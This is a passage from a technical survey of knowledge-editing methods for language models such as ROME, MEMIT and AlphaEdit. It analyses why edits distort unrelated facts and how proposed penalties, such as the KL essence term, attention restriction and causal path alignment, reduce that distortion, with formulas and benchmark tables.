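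The lower test score is good evidence of damage beyond the edited facts. The distorted ring is weaker evidence, because all twelve months were subjects of the edits, so at least some of their movement was intended. The ring also became more distorted in Mamba 2.8B, which is not a transformer.

A further test used 25 large European cities in GPT-2 XL. For each city, the researchers made one edit that moved it to the country closest to its own in the model's representations, and another that moved it to the farthest. $R$ was about 15% higher on average for the edits to the farthest country. This effect of distance is much smaller than in the artificial world, where ROME's $R$ rose more than tenfold.

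### Does the distortion cause the loss?

Nishi and colleagues argue that it does, because choosing a more distant answer is close to intervening on the representations directly. They call the evidence compelling but don't claim proof. There are at least three reasons for caution.

A more distant answer probably also needs a larger residual, which changes the weights more and leaks more to other keys. Distortion and lost accuracy could then both result from that larger change, without one causing the other. Repairing the distances while leaving the rest of the edit in place would separate these explanations. Palit and colleagues came closer to this test when they subtracted one part of an update and recall returned.

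Some of the correlation is unavoidable because of where the researchers measured the hidden states. They used the output of the second attention layer, and only one MLP remains between that point and the two-layer model's answer. An edit that ruined most answers would almost have to change these vectors. Even so, $R$ does not capture all of the damage. On the test order, MEMIT's recall loss grew by 18 points between distances 2 and 4 while $R$ hardly changed.

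The main model is a toy that represents 2,048 entities with vectors of only 24 numbers, compared with 1,600 in GPT-2 XL, so its entities probably overlap far more than those of a real model. This would make leakage unusually severe and may explain why one edit could do so much damage. Work on real models has so far mostly measured which facts tend to move together.

### Gradient similarity

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, proposed that an edit spreads to facts that the model stores in similar weights. For a fact $x$ with question $q_x$ and answer $a_x$, the gradient of the answer's probability gives the direction in which the weights would have to move to make that answer more likely. Their measure, GradSim, compares the gradients of two facts in the unedited model:

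$$\text{GradSim}(x,y) = \cos\left(\nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_x \mid q_x),\; \nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_y \mid q_y)\right)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The measure makes sense for small changes because a step of size $\eta$ along the gradient for $x$ changes the probability of $y$'s answer by about $\eta$ times the dot product of the two gradients. The probability rises if the gradients point the same way and stays about the same if they are at right angles. ROME and MEMIT do not take such steps, so the measure is only a guide to their effects.

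There is also a link to keys. Consider only the edited matrix $W$ and a single token. The gradient for a fact is then $gk^\top$, where $k$ is its key and $g$ is the direction in which its value would have to move. The similarity of two facts becomes

$$\cos(g_x, g_y)\,\cos(k_x, k_y)$$

For two questions about the same subject, the second factor is 1, but the first factor can still be low because the two answers may require moving the value in different directions.

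Qin and colleagues tested gradient similarity on RippleEdits, with ROME and MEMIT edits to GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-7B. Higher similarity correlated with more successful updates to the facts that should change, with coefficients of up to 0.85. The data fall into two clusters, which the researchers attribute to successful and failed edits. Such clusters can raise a correlation even if the trend within each is weak. The researchers found no significant correlation for facts that should stay the same, so the measure predicts wanted ripple effects much better than it predicts drift.

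Gradient similarity also helps explain some odd mistakes. After an edit made Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, the models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients for a statement and its negation were very similar, so an edit to one also changes the other. When asked which language DiCaprio speaks, the models again tended to answer "Syria", whose gradient was closer to that of the edit than the gradient for "Arabic" was. In Baichuan, a model trained on Chinese and English, gradient similarity between the two languages was near zero, and edits in one seldom carried over to the other.

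### Similar hidden states

Correlations between hidden states could be a better guide to drift. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) had proposed them as the main source of ripple effects. Baser and colleagues tested a simple version, the cosine similarity between two facts' hidden states at the subject's last token, in the last layer that appears to store facts. For each of three models, they took 1,000 pairs of facts, edited one fact in each pair using five methods, and measured how much the model's output scores for the other fact changed. The size of this change had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.92 with hidden-state similarity and 0.39 to 0.69 with gradient similarity.

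This does not contradict the result from Qin and colleagues, who tested whether the right new answer became more likely. Baser and colleagues measured the size of any change, wanted or not. The high correlations call for some caution because the researchers chose pairs that covered a wide range of effect sizes, which makes a strong correlation more likely than with random pairs. A second analysis of the same pairs in that paper gave correlations of only 0.62 to 0.71 for Llama 3.

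Facts about different subjects are often similar. Baser and colleagues looked for clusters among 11,427 facts, linking any two with a similarity above 0.7. One cluster in GPT-J contained 1,149 facts about 397 subjects, and 87.9% of its links joined facts about different subjects. Kate Winslet's citizenship alone had links to 1,257 other facts. Protecting only facts about the edited subject would miss nearly all of these. The researchers describe their analysis as correlational and did not test whether protecting the linked facts reduces the damage.

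### Proximity, entanglement and density

Huang and colleagues looked separately at wanted and unwanted changes. For each edit in their GPT-J study, they measured three properties of the surrounding facts before editing:

- *Key proximity* is the cosine similarity between the edited fact's key and a related fact's key.
- *Entanglement* is the similarity of the two facts' gradients in the edited layer, which makes it a narrower version of GradSim. It reflects how far training has left the facts dependent on the same weights.
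- *Density* is how tightly the keys of the facts to be preserved cluster together. It is 1 divided by their average squared distance from their mean.

They divided the edits into thirds by each property. Unwanted changes became more common as the preserved facts' keys got closer to the edited one, as the leakage formula would suggest. Unwanted changes also became more common as density increased, and this was the clearest pattern for preservation. Wanted changes were most frequent at moderate key proximity. When keys were very close, an edit could fail to update related facts that needed different new answers.

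Entanglement correlated with more wanted changes for most methods, but its correlation with unwanted changes was weaker. This agrees with the 2024 result on gradient similarity, so the newer study mainly adds key proximity and density as signs of drift. All three patterns are correlational. The researchers did not vary density or proximity while keeping the facts the same, so dense groups of facts may be fragile for some other reason.

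### Planning an edit together with its neighbours

Huang and colleagues used these patterns to design an editing method, Joint Neighborhood Optimization (JNO). It first builds two lists for each edit. Logical rules supply related facts that should change, such as the first lady, and a language model helps to supply facts that should stay, such as the capital and the currency. JNO then finds target values for the edit and all the related changes together, by minimising

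$$\sum_i -\log P(o_i^* \mid v_i) \;+\; \alpha\sum_i (1+d_i)\,\|v_i - Wk_i\|^2 \;+\; \beta\sum_{i<j} s_{ij}\,\|v_i - v_j\|^2$$

The first sum makes each value $v_i$ produce its new answer $o_i^*$. The second sum keeps residuals small, especially for keys close to one that must be preserved. Here $d_i$ is the highest absolute cosine similarity between $k_i$ and any preserved key. The third sum keeps the values of nearby keys close together, where $s_{ij}$ is roughly the inverse squared distance between the keys. The settings $\alpha = 1.2$ and $\beta = 0.9$ control the strength of the two penalties.

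The third sum is there because a single matrix has to produce all the values. If two keys are almost identical but their values are far apart, the matrix needs large weights to separate them, and large weights tend to disturb other facts. The reason for $d_i$ is similar. Suppose an edit must leave a preserved key's value exactly as it was, and the change to $W$ can stretch any vector by at most a factor of $B$. Only the part of $k_i$ at right angles to the preserved key can then carry the residual $r_i$, so

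$$\|r_i\| \le B\,\|k_i\|\sqrt{1-d_i^2}$$

At a similarity of 0.6, the residual can reach 80% of its maximum size. At 0.95, it can reach only 31%, which may be too little to produce the new answer.

Before changing any weights, JNO tests the planned values. It rejects the edit if the average loss per token on the main answer exceeds 1.4 (a typical token probability below about 25%), or if more than one related fact fails the same test. It writes the remaining edits with a procedure based on AlphaEdit. The table gives results for 839 RippleEdits edits to Llama 3 8B, and the scores include rejected edits. Among the other methods, SAKE, which steers the model's activations, best preserved the subject's other relations.

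| Method, % | Edit succeeds | Implied facts updated | Other relations kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAKE | 99.1 | 62.5 | 58.7 |
| JNO | 96.2 | 72.1 | 72.4 |
| JNO without the residual penalty | 94.8 | 70.8 | 56.1 |
| JNO without the closeness penalty | 95.0 | 61.2 | 68.3 |
| JNO without the check | 98.9 | 66.4 | 66.5 |

These comparisons are stronger evidence than the correlations because the researchers changed one part of the method at a time. The residual penalty mainly protects facts that should stay, and the closeness penalty mainly helps related facts change. However, the researchers removed the whole residual penalty, including the part that does not depend on $d_i$, so the experiment does not show that treating nearby preserved keys specially helps.

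JNO also requires deciding in advance which facts should change. A language model checked a sample of the RippleEdits lists and judged 92.5% of them valid. When the researchers replaced 30% of the listed facts with unrelated ones, the share of other relations preserved fell from 72.4% to 63.9%. Even perfect lists would guarantee nothing about unlisted facts, since two edits can agree on every listed fact and still differ on others.

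## ROME's penalty on essence drift

ROME, published in 2022, includes a penalty to protect the edited subject. Unlike JNO, the penalty does not require a list of facts to protect for every edit. While searching for the target value in an edit about the Space Needle, ROME compares how the edited and original models would continue "The Space Needle is a" and penalises any vector that changes the continuation much.

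### The objective

The earlier formula for the search gave only the part that makes the model predict "Paris". The full objective is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z\left(o^* \mid x_j + p\right) \;+\; \lambda_{\text{KL}}\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(P_z(\cdot \mid p')\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid p')\right)$$

Here $p'$ is the phrase "The Space Needle is a", $P$ is the unedited model's prediction and $P_z$ is the prediction with the candidate vector $z$ in place. The number $\lambda_{\text{KL}}$ sets how much the penalty counts. The KL divergence of one distribution $Q$ from another distribution $P$ is

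$$D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P) = \sum_w Q(w)\log\frac{Q(w)}{P(w)}$$

where the sum runs over every word $w$ in the vocabulary. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

Meng and colleagues chose the phrase "[subject] is a" to preserve the model's understanding of the subject's "essence". In English, "is a" usually leads to a noun for a kind of thing, so the next-word probabilities are an easily computed summary of how the model categorizes the subject. The same template works for any subject and doesn't require collecting facts about it first.

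The summary contains almost nothing about the tower's height or builder, and it covers only one word. If the original model would write "a famous tower" and the edited one "a famous restaurant", the next word is "famous" both times and the penalty is zero.

The code may check even less than the formula suggests. Hugging Face's *compute v*, a hosted copy of ROME's code for this step, runs the model on "The Space Needle is a" but reads the prediction at the subject's last token, where it inserts the new vector. The words "is a" come later, so they cannot affect that prediction. The code compares the probabilities for the word right after "The Space Needle", which is likely to be "is", "was" or a comma whether the subject is a tower or a restaurant. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) also describes the term as a penalty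 on the output at the subject's last token. This version probably still helps stop the model from writing "Paris" straight after the name, but it is a poor test of category.

### How weak the penalty can be

An invented example, which follows the formula in the paper, shows the size of the penalty. Suppose that only three words can follow "The Space Needle is a":

| Next word | Original model | With the candidate vector |
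|---|---|---|
| tower | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| landmark | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| restaurant | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The candidate vector has made "restaurant" the most likely word, which is a clear case of essence drift. The divergence, using natural logarithms, is

$$0.3\log\frac{0.3}{0.6} + 0.3\log\frac{0.3}{0.3} + 0.4\log\frac{0.4}{0.1} \approx -0.208 + 0 + 0.555 = 0.347$$

In the MEMIT paper, Meng and colleagues report a weight of 0.0625 for their ROME runs on GPT-J, which makes the penalty $0.0625 \times 0.347 \approx 0.022$. Raising the probability of "Paris" from 0.90 to 0.92 lowers the first term of the objective by $\log(0.92/0.90)$, which is also about 0.022. A gain of two percentage points on an already very likely answer would therefore offset the penalty for changing the tower into a restaurant.

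A complete change of category also incurs only a small penalty. If the edited model assigned probability 1 to "restaurant", the divergence would be $\log 10 \approx 2.3$ and the penalty 0.144. Early in the search, doubling the probability of "Paris" from 1% to 2% lowers the negative log-likelihood by 0.69, almost five times as much.

The stopping rule weakens the penalty further. ROME ends the search as soon as the total loss falls below 0.05, even if more steps would reduce the divergence. In the example, the penalty contributes 0.022 to that total. Leaving aside the size penalty described below, the search could stop once the probability of "Paris" reached about 97%, with "restaurant" still the most likely category.

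The penalty also has no effect on the first step. The divergence starts at its minimum of zero, where its gradient is also zero, so the target answer alone determines the direction. ROME uses the Adam optimiser, whose first step moves each entry by about the learning rate of 0.5. A GPT-2 XL value vector has 1,600 entries, so the total change has a length of about 20.

The ROME paper's appendix instead sets $\lambda_{\text{KL}}$ to 100, which is 1,600 times as large. The penalty in the restaurant example would then be 34.7. A vector that left the category unchanged would have a lower total loss even if it gave "Paris" a probability of only one in a hundred trillion. To get below the stopping threshold, the search would also have to bring the divergence under 0.0005. A penalty this strong would allow almost no visible essence drift.

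The two figures cannot describe the same runs. The MEMIT paper gives 0.0625 as the default in ROME's released code, and Park, Kim and Jo (2025), in *SUIT*, used that value for ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit and four other methods, so the smaller weight is the better guide to what people run. MEMIT's published objective contains no KL term, so anyone implementing MEMIT from its equations alone would leave the term out.

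### Which way round the divergence goes

Swapping the two distributions in a KL divergence changes the result. The ROME paper and Shi and colleagues put the edited prediction first, as in the formula above, so the edited model's probabilities weight the sum. Park and colleagues put the original prediction first. The table compares the two versions for three changes to the invented example. In the last row, "hotel" starts with a probability of 0.001 and "restaurant" with 0.099.

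| Change | Edited prediction first | Original prediction first |
|---|---|---|
| "Restaurant" rises from 0.1 to 0.4, "tower" falls to 0.3 | 0.347 | 0.277 |
| "Landmark" falls from 0.3 to 0.001, "tower" rises to 0.899 | 0.358 | 1.469 |
| "Hotel" rises from 0.001 to 0.301, "tower" falls to 0.3 | 1.510 | 0.410 |

ROME puts the edited prediction first, which makes the penalty large when the model adopts a category that originally had a very low probability, and small when it drops one that had a high probability. Putting the original prediction first has the opposite effect. ROME's order seems better against essence drift, since turning the tower into a hotel is a worse error than no longer calling it a landmark. The two versions are almost equal for small changes, so the order matters only when the prediction has already changed a lot.

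The code agrees with the ROME paper, though it is easy to misread. It uses a function from the machine-learning library PyTorch that weights the sum by its second argument, which here is the edited prediction. The version that Park and colleagues print may therefore differ only in notation, not in what they ran.

### The size penalty and the norm cap

ROME-style code also limits the change to the vector directly, without using any prompt. If $v$ is the original value and $\delta = z - v$ is the change, the Hugging Face copy adds the penalty

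$$\lambda_{\text{size}}\,\frac{\|\delta\|}{\|v\|^2}$$

The MEMIT paper gives a weight of 0.5 for this penalty when running ROME on GPT-J, while the ROME paper gives 0.0015.

Because the penalty is divided by the square of the original vector's length, the same proportional change receives a smaller penalty in a model with longer vectors, unless someone adjusts the weight. A change as long as the value vector itself adds a penalty of $0.5/\|v\|$, which is 0.05 for a vector of length 10 and 0.005 for one of length 100.

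Published formulas for this penalty also differ. Shi and colleagues use $\|\delta\|$, and Park and colleagues use $\|\delta\|^2$. With a weight of 0.5, the squared penalty would equal 50 for a change of length 10, far more than any other term in the objective. The code contains a disabled squared version, so the published squared formula is probably a simplification or a leftover.

The norm cap is a hard limit. After each step of the search, if $\delta$ is longer than a fixed multiple of the original vector's length, the code shortens it to that limit. MEMIT applies its cap to the hidden state leaving the last edited layer. The change can be at most 3/4 of the hidden state's length in GPT-J, and 3/10 in GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion parameters.

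Unlike the KL term, the cap guarantees a limit on how far the hidden state can turn. A change of length $c\|h\|$, with $c$ below 1, can turn a hidden state $h$ by at most $\arcsin c$. For $c = 3/10$ this is about 17 degrees, so the cosine similarity between the old and new states stays above 0.95. For $c = 3/4$ it is about 49 degrees, and the similarity can fall to 0.66. These limits apply to the planned target, and the hidden state that the edited weights produce can differ from it.

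Neither limit depends on what the change means. Both apply equally to a vector that moves the tower to Paris and to one of equal length that turns it into a restaurant. Later work adds other limits, such as the early stopping and norm constraint in *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025).

### The argument for the KL penalty

Meng and colleagues explain the KL term in a sentence or two. Spelled out, the argument that it prevents drift needs three premises:

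1. The words likely to follow "The Space Needle is a" capture what the model takes the Space Needle to be.
2. If these probabilities stay the same, the model's representation of the subject stays roughly the same too.
3. The harm from an edit falls mainly on the edited subject.

One prompt probably doesn't capture the subject's identity, because a subject can keep its category and lose many of its other properties. After the edit that changed Messi's native language to Chinese, the model could still complete "Lionel Messi is a" with "footballer" while changing his club to Shanghai Shenhua. In an example from *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*, an edit made Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft. When asked which college Microsoft's founder attended, the edited model answered "Steve Jobs". The model would presumably have completed "Microsoft is a" with "company" both before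 and after the edit, so the penalty would have missed this error.

Sometimes the subject's category changes despite the penalty. Meng and colleagues used ROME to make GPT-2 XL attribute *Sonic Drift 2*, a video game, to Microsoft. One continuation from the edited model then described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office, although another still mentioned a game studio. After the same edit, GPT-J still described it as a game. Meng and colleagues think the larger model may preserve a subject's essence better because it has more memory capacity. They note that essence drift is hard to measure and easier to spot by reading the output. These few selected samples don't show how often it happens.

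Some edits should change the subject's category. Another edit in the ROME paper changes Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. "Pierre Curie is a" should then lead to "physician" instead of "physicist", and the paper counts it as a success when the edited model calls him a physician. The penalty formula works against this result. A weight of 0.0625 is low enough for the edit to succeed, but a weight of 100 could block it. Raising the weight therefore has a drawback, at least for edits to a person's occupation or an object's type.

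**Similar predictions mean similar representations.** This premise is weaker still. Many different vectors can produce the same probabilities for one word. For a small change $\delta$, the divergence is approximately

$$\tfrac12\,\delta^\top F\delta$$

where the matrix $F$ records how sensitive the predicted probabilities are to each direction of change. If only three words are possible, $F$ has a rank of at most 2, because the three probabilities must add up to 1 and only two of them can vary independently. In a model whose value vectors have 1,600 entries, at least 1,598 independent directions then have no penalty to this approximation. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of words, so few directions are completely free, but $F$ weights words by their probability, and the many improbable ones add little.

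Park and colleagues computed $\delta$ for 1,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B Instruct, with both the KL term and the size penalty in place. For each edit, they also found two directions that were especially effective at replacing the old answer with the new one. Only 24% of the squared length of $\delta$ lay in the plane of those two directions. Adding just that part of $\delta$ to the hidden state gave the new answer an average probability of 0.67.

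Park and colleagues conclude that much of the usual change is less essential to the edit. However, adding only the other 76% gave the new answer a probability of 0.59, so that part also had a substantial effect. The experiment shows that the penalties allow many different solutions. Determining how much of the remaining change is drift would require testing what else that change alters.

For a single edit, the evidence mostly supports the view that the harm falls on the edited subject. *Relation Also Knows* found that most of the damage from a ROME edit is to other facts about the same subject. *But is it really in Rome*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that after an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model still completed "The famous tower in Rome is called the" with "Colosseum". The post reports the same pattern for many other examples. The model retrieves the new value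 only when the prompt contains the subject's name.

The premise becomes less accurate as edits accumulate, because each one slightly changes the values returned for other keys. The KL term includes no other subjects, and ROME relies on the covariance in the weight update to protect them. The damage to the subject's other facts is also a problem for the penalty, since ROME includes the KL term to protect the edited subject.

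### What the ablations leave open

The most direct test would be to run the same edits with the KL term weighted at 0, 0.0625 and 100, then compare how well the model keeps the subject's category and other relations. No ablation in the work described here on ROME, MEMIT and their successors does this. In the MEMIT paper, Meng and colleagues varied the edited layers, the type of module and the weight on the covariance. Shi and colleagues tested seven variants of their own method, none of which removes only the KL term.

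Park and colleagues came closest. Starting from AlphaEdit on Llama 3, they replaced the usual search, including both penalties, with one that confines the change to two directions. After 1,000 edits in batches of 100, the results were:

| CounterFact, % | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit with the usual penalties | 97.3 | 88.7 | 31.0 |
| AlphaEdit with the two-direction limit | 99.7 | 83.8 | 44.6 |

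These scores are stricter than the usual CounterFact scores because the model has to generate the right answer. The new limit preserved more facts about other subjects, but paraphrase scores were about five points lower. This suggests that the usual penalties fail to prevent some avoidable damage, but it is weak evidence about the KL term, since the experiment replaced both penalties at once with a new constraint. The specificity test also measures effects on neighbouring subjects, while the KL term is meant to protect the edited one.

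## Later limits on the new value vector

ROME's penalties rule out few of the vectors that would make a model answer "Paris", so the search can easily find one that also has unwanted effects. Researchers have since examined the vectors it finds, identified faults and proposed a limit for each. Most of these limits change the search but not the closed-form write, so they work with ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit.

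### Too much confidence in the new answer

An edited model usually assigns a much higher probability to the new fact than to facts it learned in training. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, measured this on 1,000 CounterFact edits, made one at a time. Unedited Llama 3 8B gave facts from training an average probability of 0.49. After edits with EMMET, a version of ROME that can write several facts at once, the new facts averaged 0.99.

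ROME's stopping rule explains much of this, because the search ends early only when the total loss falls below 0.05, which requires a probability of at least about 95% for the new answer. Gupta and colleagues stop as soon as the new answer is the most probable next token after every prefixed prompt, a rule they call most-probable early stopping. An answer can rank first with a probability well below one half, and the average probability for EMMET edits fell to 0.61. The time per edit fell from 7.65 to 1.86 seconds. A shorter search should leave a smaller residual and so cause less drift, because leakage to other keys is proportional to the residual.

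The table shows scores after 10,000 edits in batches of 100, first with the usual search and then with early stopping.

| CounterFact, % | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, EMMET | 85.0 → 93.0 | 75.1 → 86.1 | 49.1 → 55.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit | 72.7 → 88.4 | 63.4 → 82.1 | 52.9 → 56.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, MEMIT | 49.7 → 65.8 | 49.3 → 57.6 | 51.3 → 50.3 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 94.0 → 91.4 | 79.9 → 73.7 | 57.9 → 61.7 |

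For EMMET and AlphaEdit, early stopping improved all three scores. Efficacy probably rose because each new edit did less damage to the earlier ones.

Specificity did not improve with MEMIT on Llama 3. Both scores are close to the 50% expected from random choice, so the model could already no longer distinguish old objects from new ones, and gentler edits did not preserve that ability.

With MEMIT on GPT-2 XL, early stopping lowered paraphrase scores by six points, apparently because the search stopped too soon. In the test of single edits, the average probability of a new fact dropped from 0.65 to 0.14, well below the unedited model's 0.39 for facts it had already learned. MEMIT writes slightly less than the full residual, so a target that only just ranks the new answer first may no longer do so once written into the weights. The same paper adds a norm constraint on the weights, which matters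 mainly when edits accumulate.

### Too much attention to the subject

An edit can also interfere with other facts when its subject appears earlier in the text. After a ROME edit changed the Eiffel Tower's location to New York, GPT-J tended to put the Pyramids there too if the prompt mentioned the tower. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, tested this on 1,683 facts, one edit at a time. On ordinary questions about other subjects, GPT-J ranked the right answer above the edited one 82.4% of the time before editing and 80.3% after. When the prompt first stated the edited fact, this rate fell from 62.0% to 30.4%. On questions about the edited subject's other relations, it fell from 79.7% to 11.9%.

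The researchers traced the problem to attention. Each attention layer has several heads, and each head divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens so far. These weights determine how much the head copies from each token. They depend on the hidden states, so changing the hidden state at the subject's last token can change how much weight that token receives. In the edited model, some heads gave that token far more weight than before, and the wrong answer was more probable where this increase was larger (correlations of 0.55 and 0.53 on the two harder tests).

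Wang and colleagues then ran the edited model with the original model's attention weights in ten consecutive layers. The probability of the wrong answer fell by 54% on one test and by 90% on the other. The edited weights were still in place, so this is good evidence that much of the damage depends on how strongly the model reads the new vector, not only on what the vector contains.

Their remedy, selective attention drift restriction (SADR), adds a penalty to the search for the target value:

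$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{l}\sum_{h\in H_l} D_{\text{KL}}\left(A_{l,h}(x_j+p)\,\|\,A^{z}_{l,h}(x_j+p)\right)$$

$A_{l,h}$ is the set of attention weights from the prompt's last token to earlier tokens in head $h$ of layer $l$, and $A^z_{l,h}$ is the same set with the candidate vector $z$ in place. The sum includes only the heads in $H_l$, which are those that now give the subject's last token more weight than any head in that layer did in the original model. Penalising every head instead worsened both edit success and specificity, so some changes in attention are apparently harmless or even necessary.

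For ROME edits to GPT-J, the penalty raised the score on the subject's other relations from 11.9% to 27.8%, and the score when the prompt stated the edited fact from 30.4% to 49.4%. It recovered only 23% of the loss on other relations but about 60% of the loss when the prompt stated the edit. Efficacy hardly changed, while paraphrase scores fell from 99.6% to 96.4%. Across three models and three editing methods, the largest paraphrase loss was 3.6 points.

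Wang and colleagues also varied the number of search steps, the learning rate and the weight of ROME's penalty on essence drift. None of these adjustments balanced edit success and specificity as well as the attention penalty did. This is one of the few experiments to vary the essence-drift weight, although it measured answers and not the subject's category.

### Earlier text that brings back the old answer

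Some edits work on a bare prompt but fail when a few words of related text come before it. For example, after an edit that makes Michael Jordan a soccer player, the model may answer "basketball" again if the preceding text mentions FIBA, the international basketball federation. In *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of such cases called CHED. They took words linked to each fact in Wikidata, a public database of facts, and had a language model write a sentence around each word to place before the prompt.

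This is not strictly drift, because the edit fails to change something it should. It still concerns the value vector, since a vector that the search has fitted to a few prefixes may carry information about those prefixes instead of the fact. MEMIT's prefixes are short texts that start with words such as "The" or "Because" and have little to do with the edit. The researchers found that the model's internal vectors differed more between prefixes after MEMIT edits than before.

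Their method, CoRE, makes two changes to MEMIT. It builds the prefixes from the subject, the old object and the new object, and it penalises differences between the hidden states $h_i^l$ that result from different prefixes:

$$\frac{\lambda}{LD}\sum_{l}\sum_{i<j}\|h_i^l-h_j^l\|^2$$

$L$ is the number of layers in the sum and $D$ is the number of entries in a hidden state. For $N$ prefixes, the sum over pairs equals $N$ times the total squared distance from the average hidden state, so the sum penalizes variance. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B after 1,000 edits. An edit counts as successful only if the model writes the new answer and never writes the old one.

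| % | No prefix | Prefix contains old answer | Prefix contains a related word | Paraphrases | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 90.9 | 46.4 | 72.7 | 73.2 | 34.7 |
| With new prefixes | 92.7 | 49.8 | 80.1 | 79.1 | 35.3 |
| With new prefixes and penalty | 92.4 | 55.4 | 83.1 | 79.7 | 34.8 |

The new prefixes account for most of the improvement on paraphrases and related words, and the penalty helps most when the prefix contains the old answer. Unlike the other limits, CoRE barely reduces edit success. It also does almost nothing to protect other facts, and specificity in Mistral 7B went from 25.9% to 25.6%. This is because the penalty is on variance across prefixes, and a change that is the same after every prefix adds none. For example, a vector that made the Space Needle a restaurant in every context would incur no penalty.

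### A shortcut past the relation

The edit that made Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft suggests that a model can give the edited answer whenever the subject appears, whatever the question. *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* introduced the EVOKE benchmark to measure this. The benchmark includes four kinds of prompts for which the edited answer is wrong: questions that chain several facts, questions about the edited subject's other relations, questions about other subjects, and prompts with distracting text in front.

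*REACT* (2025), another editing method, gives plain definitions of EVOKE's measures. Two of them are the probability of the edited answer and the probability of the correct answer. The Editing Overfit Score compares these two. Despite the name, a higher score is better, because the correct answer is more probable than the edited one in more cases.

The paper that introduced EVOKE also proposed a remedy called Learn the Inference. It adds three groups of constraints to the search, one for each stage of a model's fact retrieval, and uses extra example prompts to guide the result.

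Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Path Alignment*, blame the objective itself. The usual search requires only that the model produce the new answer, so the vector can encode "Paris" directly and make the relation irrelevant. In symbols, the edited model satisfies

$$P(o^* \mid s, r) \approx P(o^* \mid s)$$

where $s$ is the subject and $r$ the relation. The researchers support this with causal tracing on 100 edits. After editing, the answer depended much more on the MLP output at the subject's last token, while the contribution of the relation's last token grew much less. This alone is weak evidence, because ROME writes at the subject's last token and any successful edit there should increase that token's contribution. The results of their alternative are more informative.

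Causal Path Alignment replaces the single search with two. For the Space Needle edit, the first search works at the last token of "is in downtown", in a layer above the edited one. It finds a hidden state $h_r^*$ that makes the model predict "Paris", with a KL penalty that limits other changes to the prediction. The second search returns to the subject's last token and looks for a value $v$ that produces this state:

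$$\min_v\;\|\mathcal F(v,p)-h_r^*\|$$

Here $\mathcal F(v,p)$ is the hidden state at the relation's last token when the model runs prompt $p$ with $v$ in place. The second search has to match a whole hidden state (1,600 numbers in GPT-2 XL) instead of raising the probability of "Paris", which leaves fewer solutions. It doesn't completely close the shortcut, because attention in layers above $h_r^*$ can still read the subject's token directly, and the objective doesn't prevent this.

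The next table compares ROME with both remedies. The first two columns of scores come from CounterFact with added questions about the subject's other relations, and the last three come from EVOKE.

| Model | Method | Efficacy | Other relations kept | Edited answer's probability | Correct answer's probability | Overfit Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | ROME | 100.0 | 52.8 | 53.1 | 1.9 | 6.1 |
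| | Learn the Inference | 99.8 | 82.5 | 9.0 | 3.5 | 32.5 |
| | Causal Path Alignment | 99.6 | 83.5 | 7.8 | 3.1 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | ROME | 99.8 | 70.7 | 16.6 | 9.3 | 42.6 |
| | Learn the Inference | 99.5 | 84.6 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 52.8 |
| | Causal Path Alignment | 96.2 | 92.2 | 0.8 | 8.5 | 76.2 |

Both remedies make the edited answer much less likely where it doesn't belong, but neither does much to restore the correct one. In Qwen2.5, Causal Path Alignment raised the Overfit Score by more than 30 points because the wrong answer's probability fell almost to zero. The correct answer became slightly less probable than under plain ROME.

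Adding Causal Path Alignment lowers efficacy by an amount that varies by model. In Qwen2.5 7B, efficacy fell from 99.8% to 96.2% for ROME, from 100% to 93.8% for MEMIT and from 100% to 92.0% for AlphaEdit. Liu and colleagues do not include paraphrases in these comparisons, though most of the other limits reduce performance most on paraphrases.

Without the second search, editing only at the relation's token preserved the subject's other facts, but the score on other subjects fell to between 20% and 35%. RETS, an earlier method from the same researchers, had the same weakness without its subject constraint.

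### The learning rate

Part of the problem may have a simpler cause, the learning rate. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, point out that most locate-and-edit methods inherited a rate of 0.5 from ROME and MEMIT, which makes even the first step of the search very large.

Ye and colleagues found that the usual learning rate produced target vectors of abnormal length, even after the norm cap had shortened them. Lowering the rate to 0.01 brought their lengths back into the normal range. In Llama 3.1 8B, MEMIT with only this change outperformed MEMIT with Learn the Inference on every measure compared.

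This result makes the gains from more elaborate limits harder to interpret, since some of these limits may only be correcting for a badly chosen learning rate. But it doesn't show that the limits are useless. Learn the Inference used the high rate, so it might still help at the lower one. Wang and colleagues had also tried different learning rates for ROME in GPT-J, and their attention penalty still gave a better balance.

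The same paper questions EVOKE's use of text continuation, since people mostly use current models by asking questions in a chat. Ye and colleagues put EVOKE's multi-hop questions to edited models as ordinary chat messages, and a language model graded the replies. Qwen3.5-9B scored 65.8 out of 100 for consistency with the new fact after ROME edits, compared with 6.4 before editing. In 81.3% of the correct replies, the edited model worked through the intermediate fact first. Poor multi-hop scores therefore partly reflect the test format.

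The chat test did not cover the subject's other relations. On EVOKE's text prompts, the same edited model still preferred the edited answer on 67.3% of questions about those relations, compared with 6.3% before editing, so this kind of drift has not disappeared in newer models.

### Limiting the direction of the change

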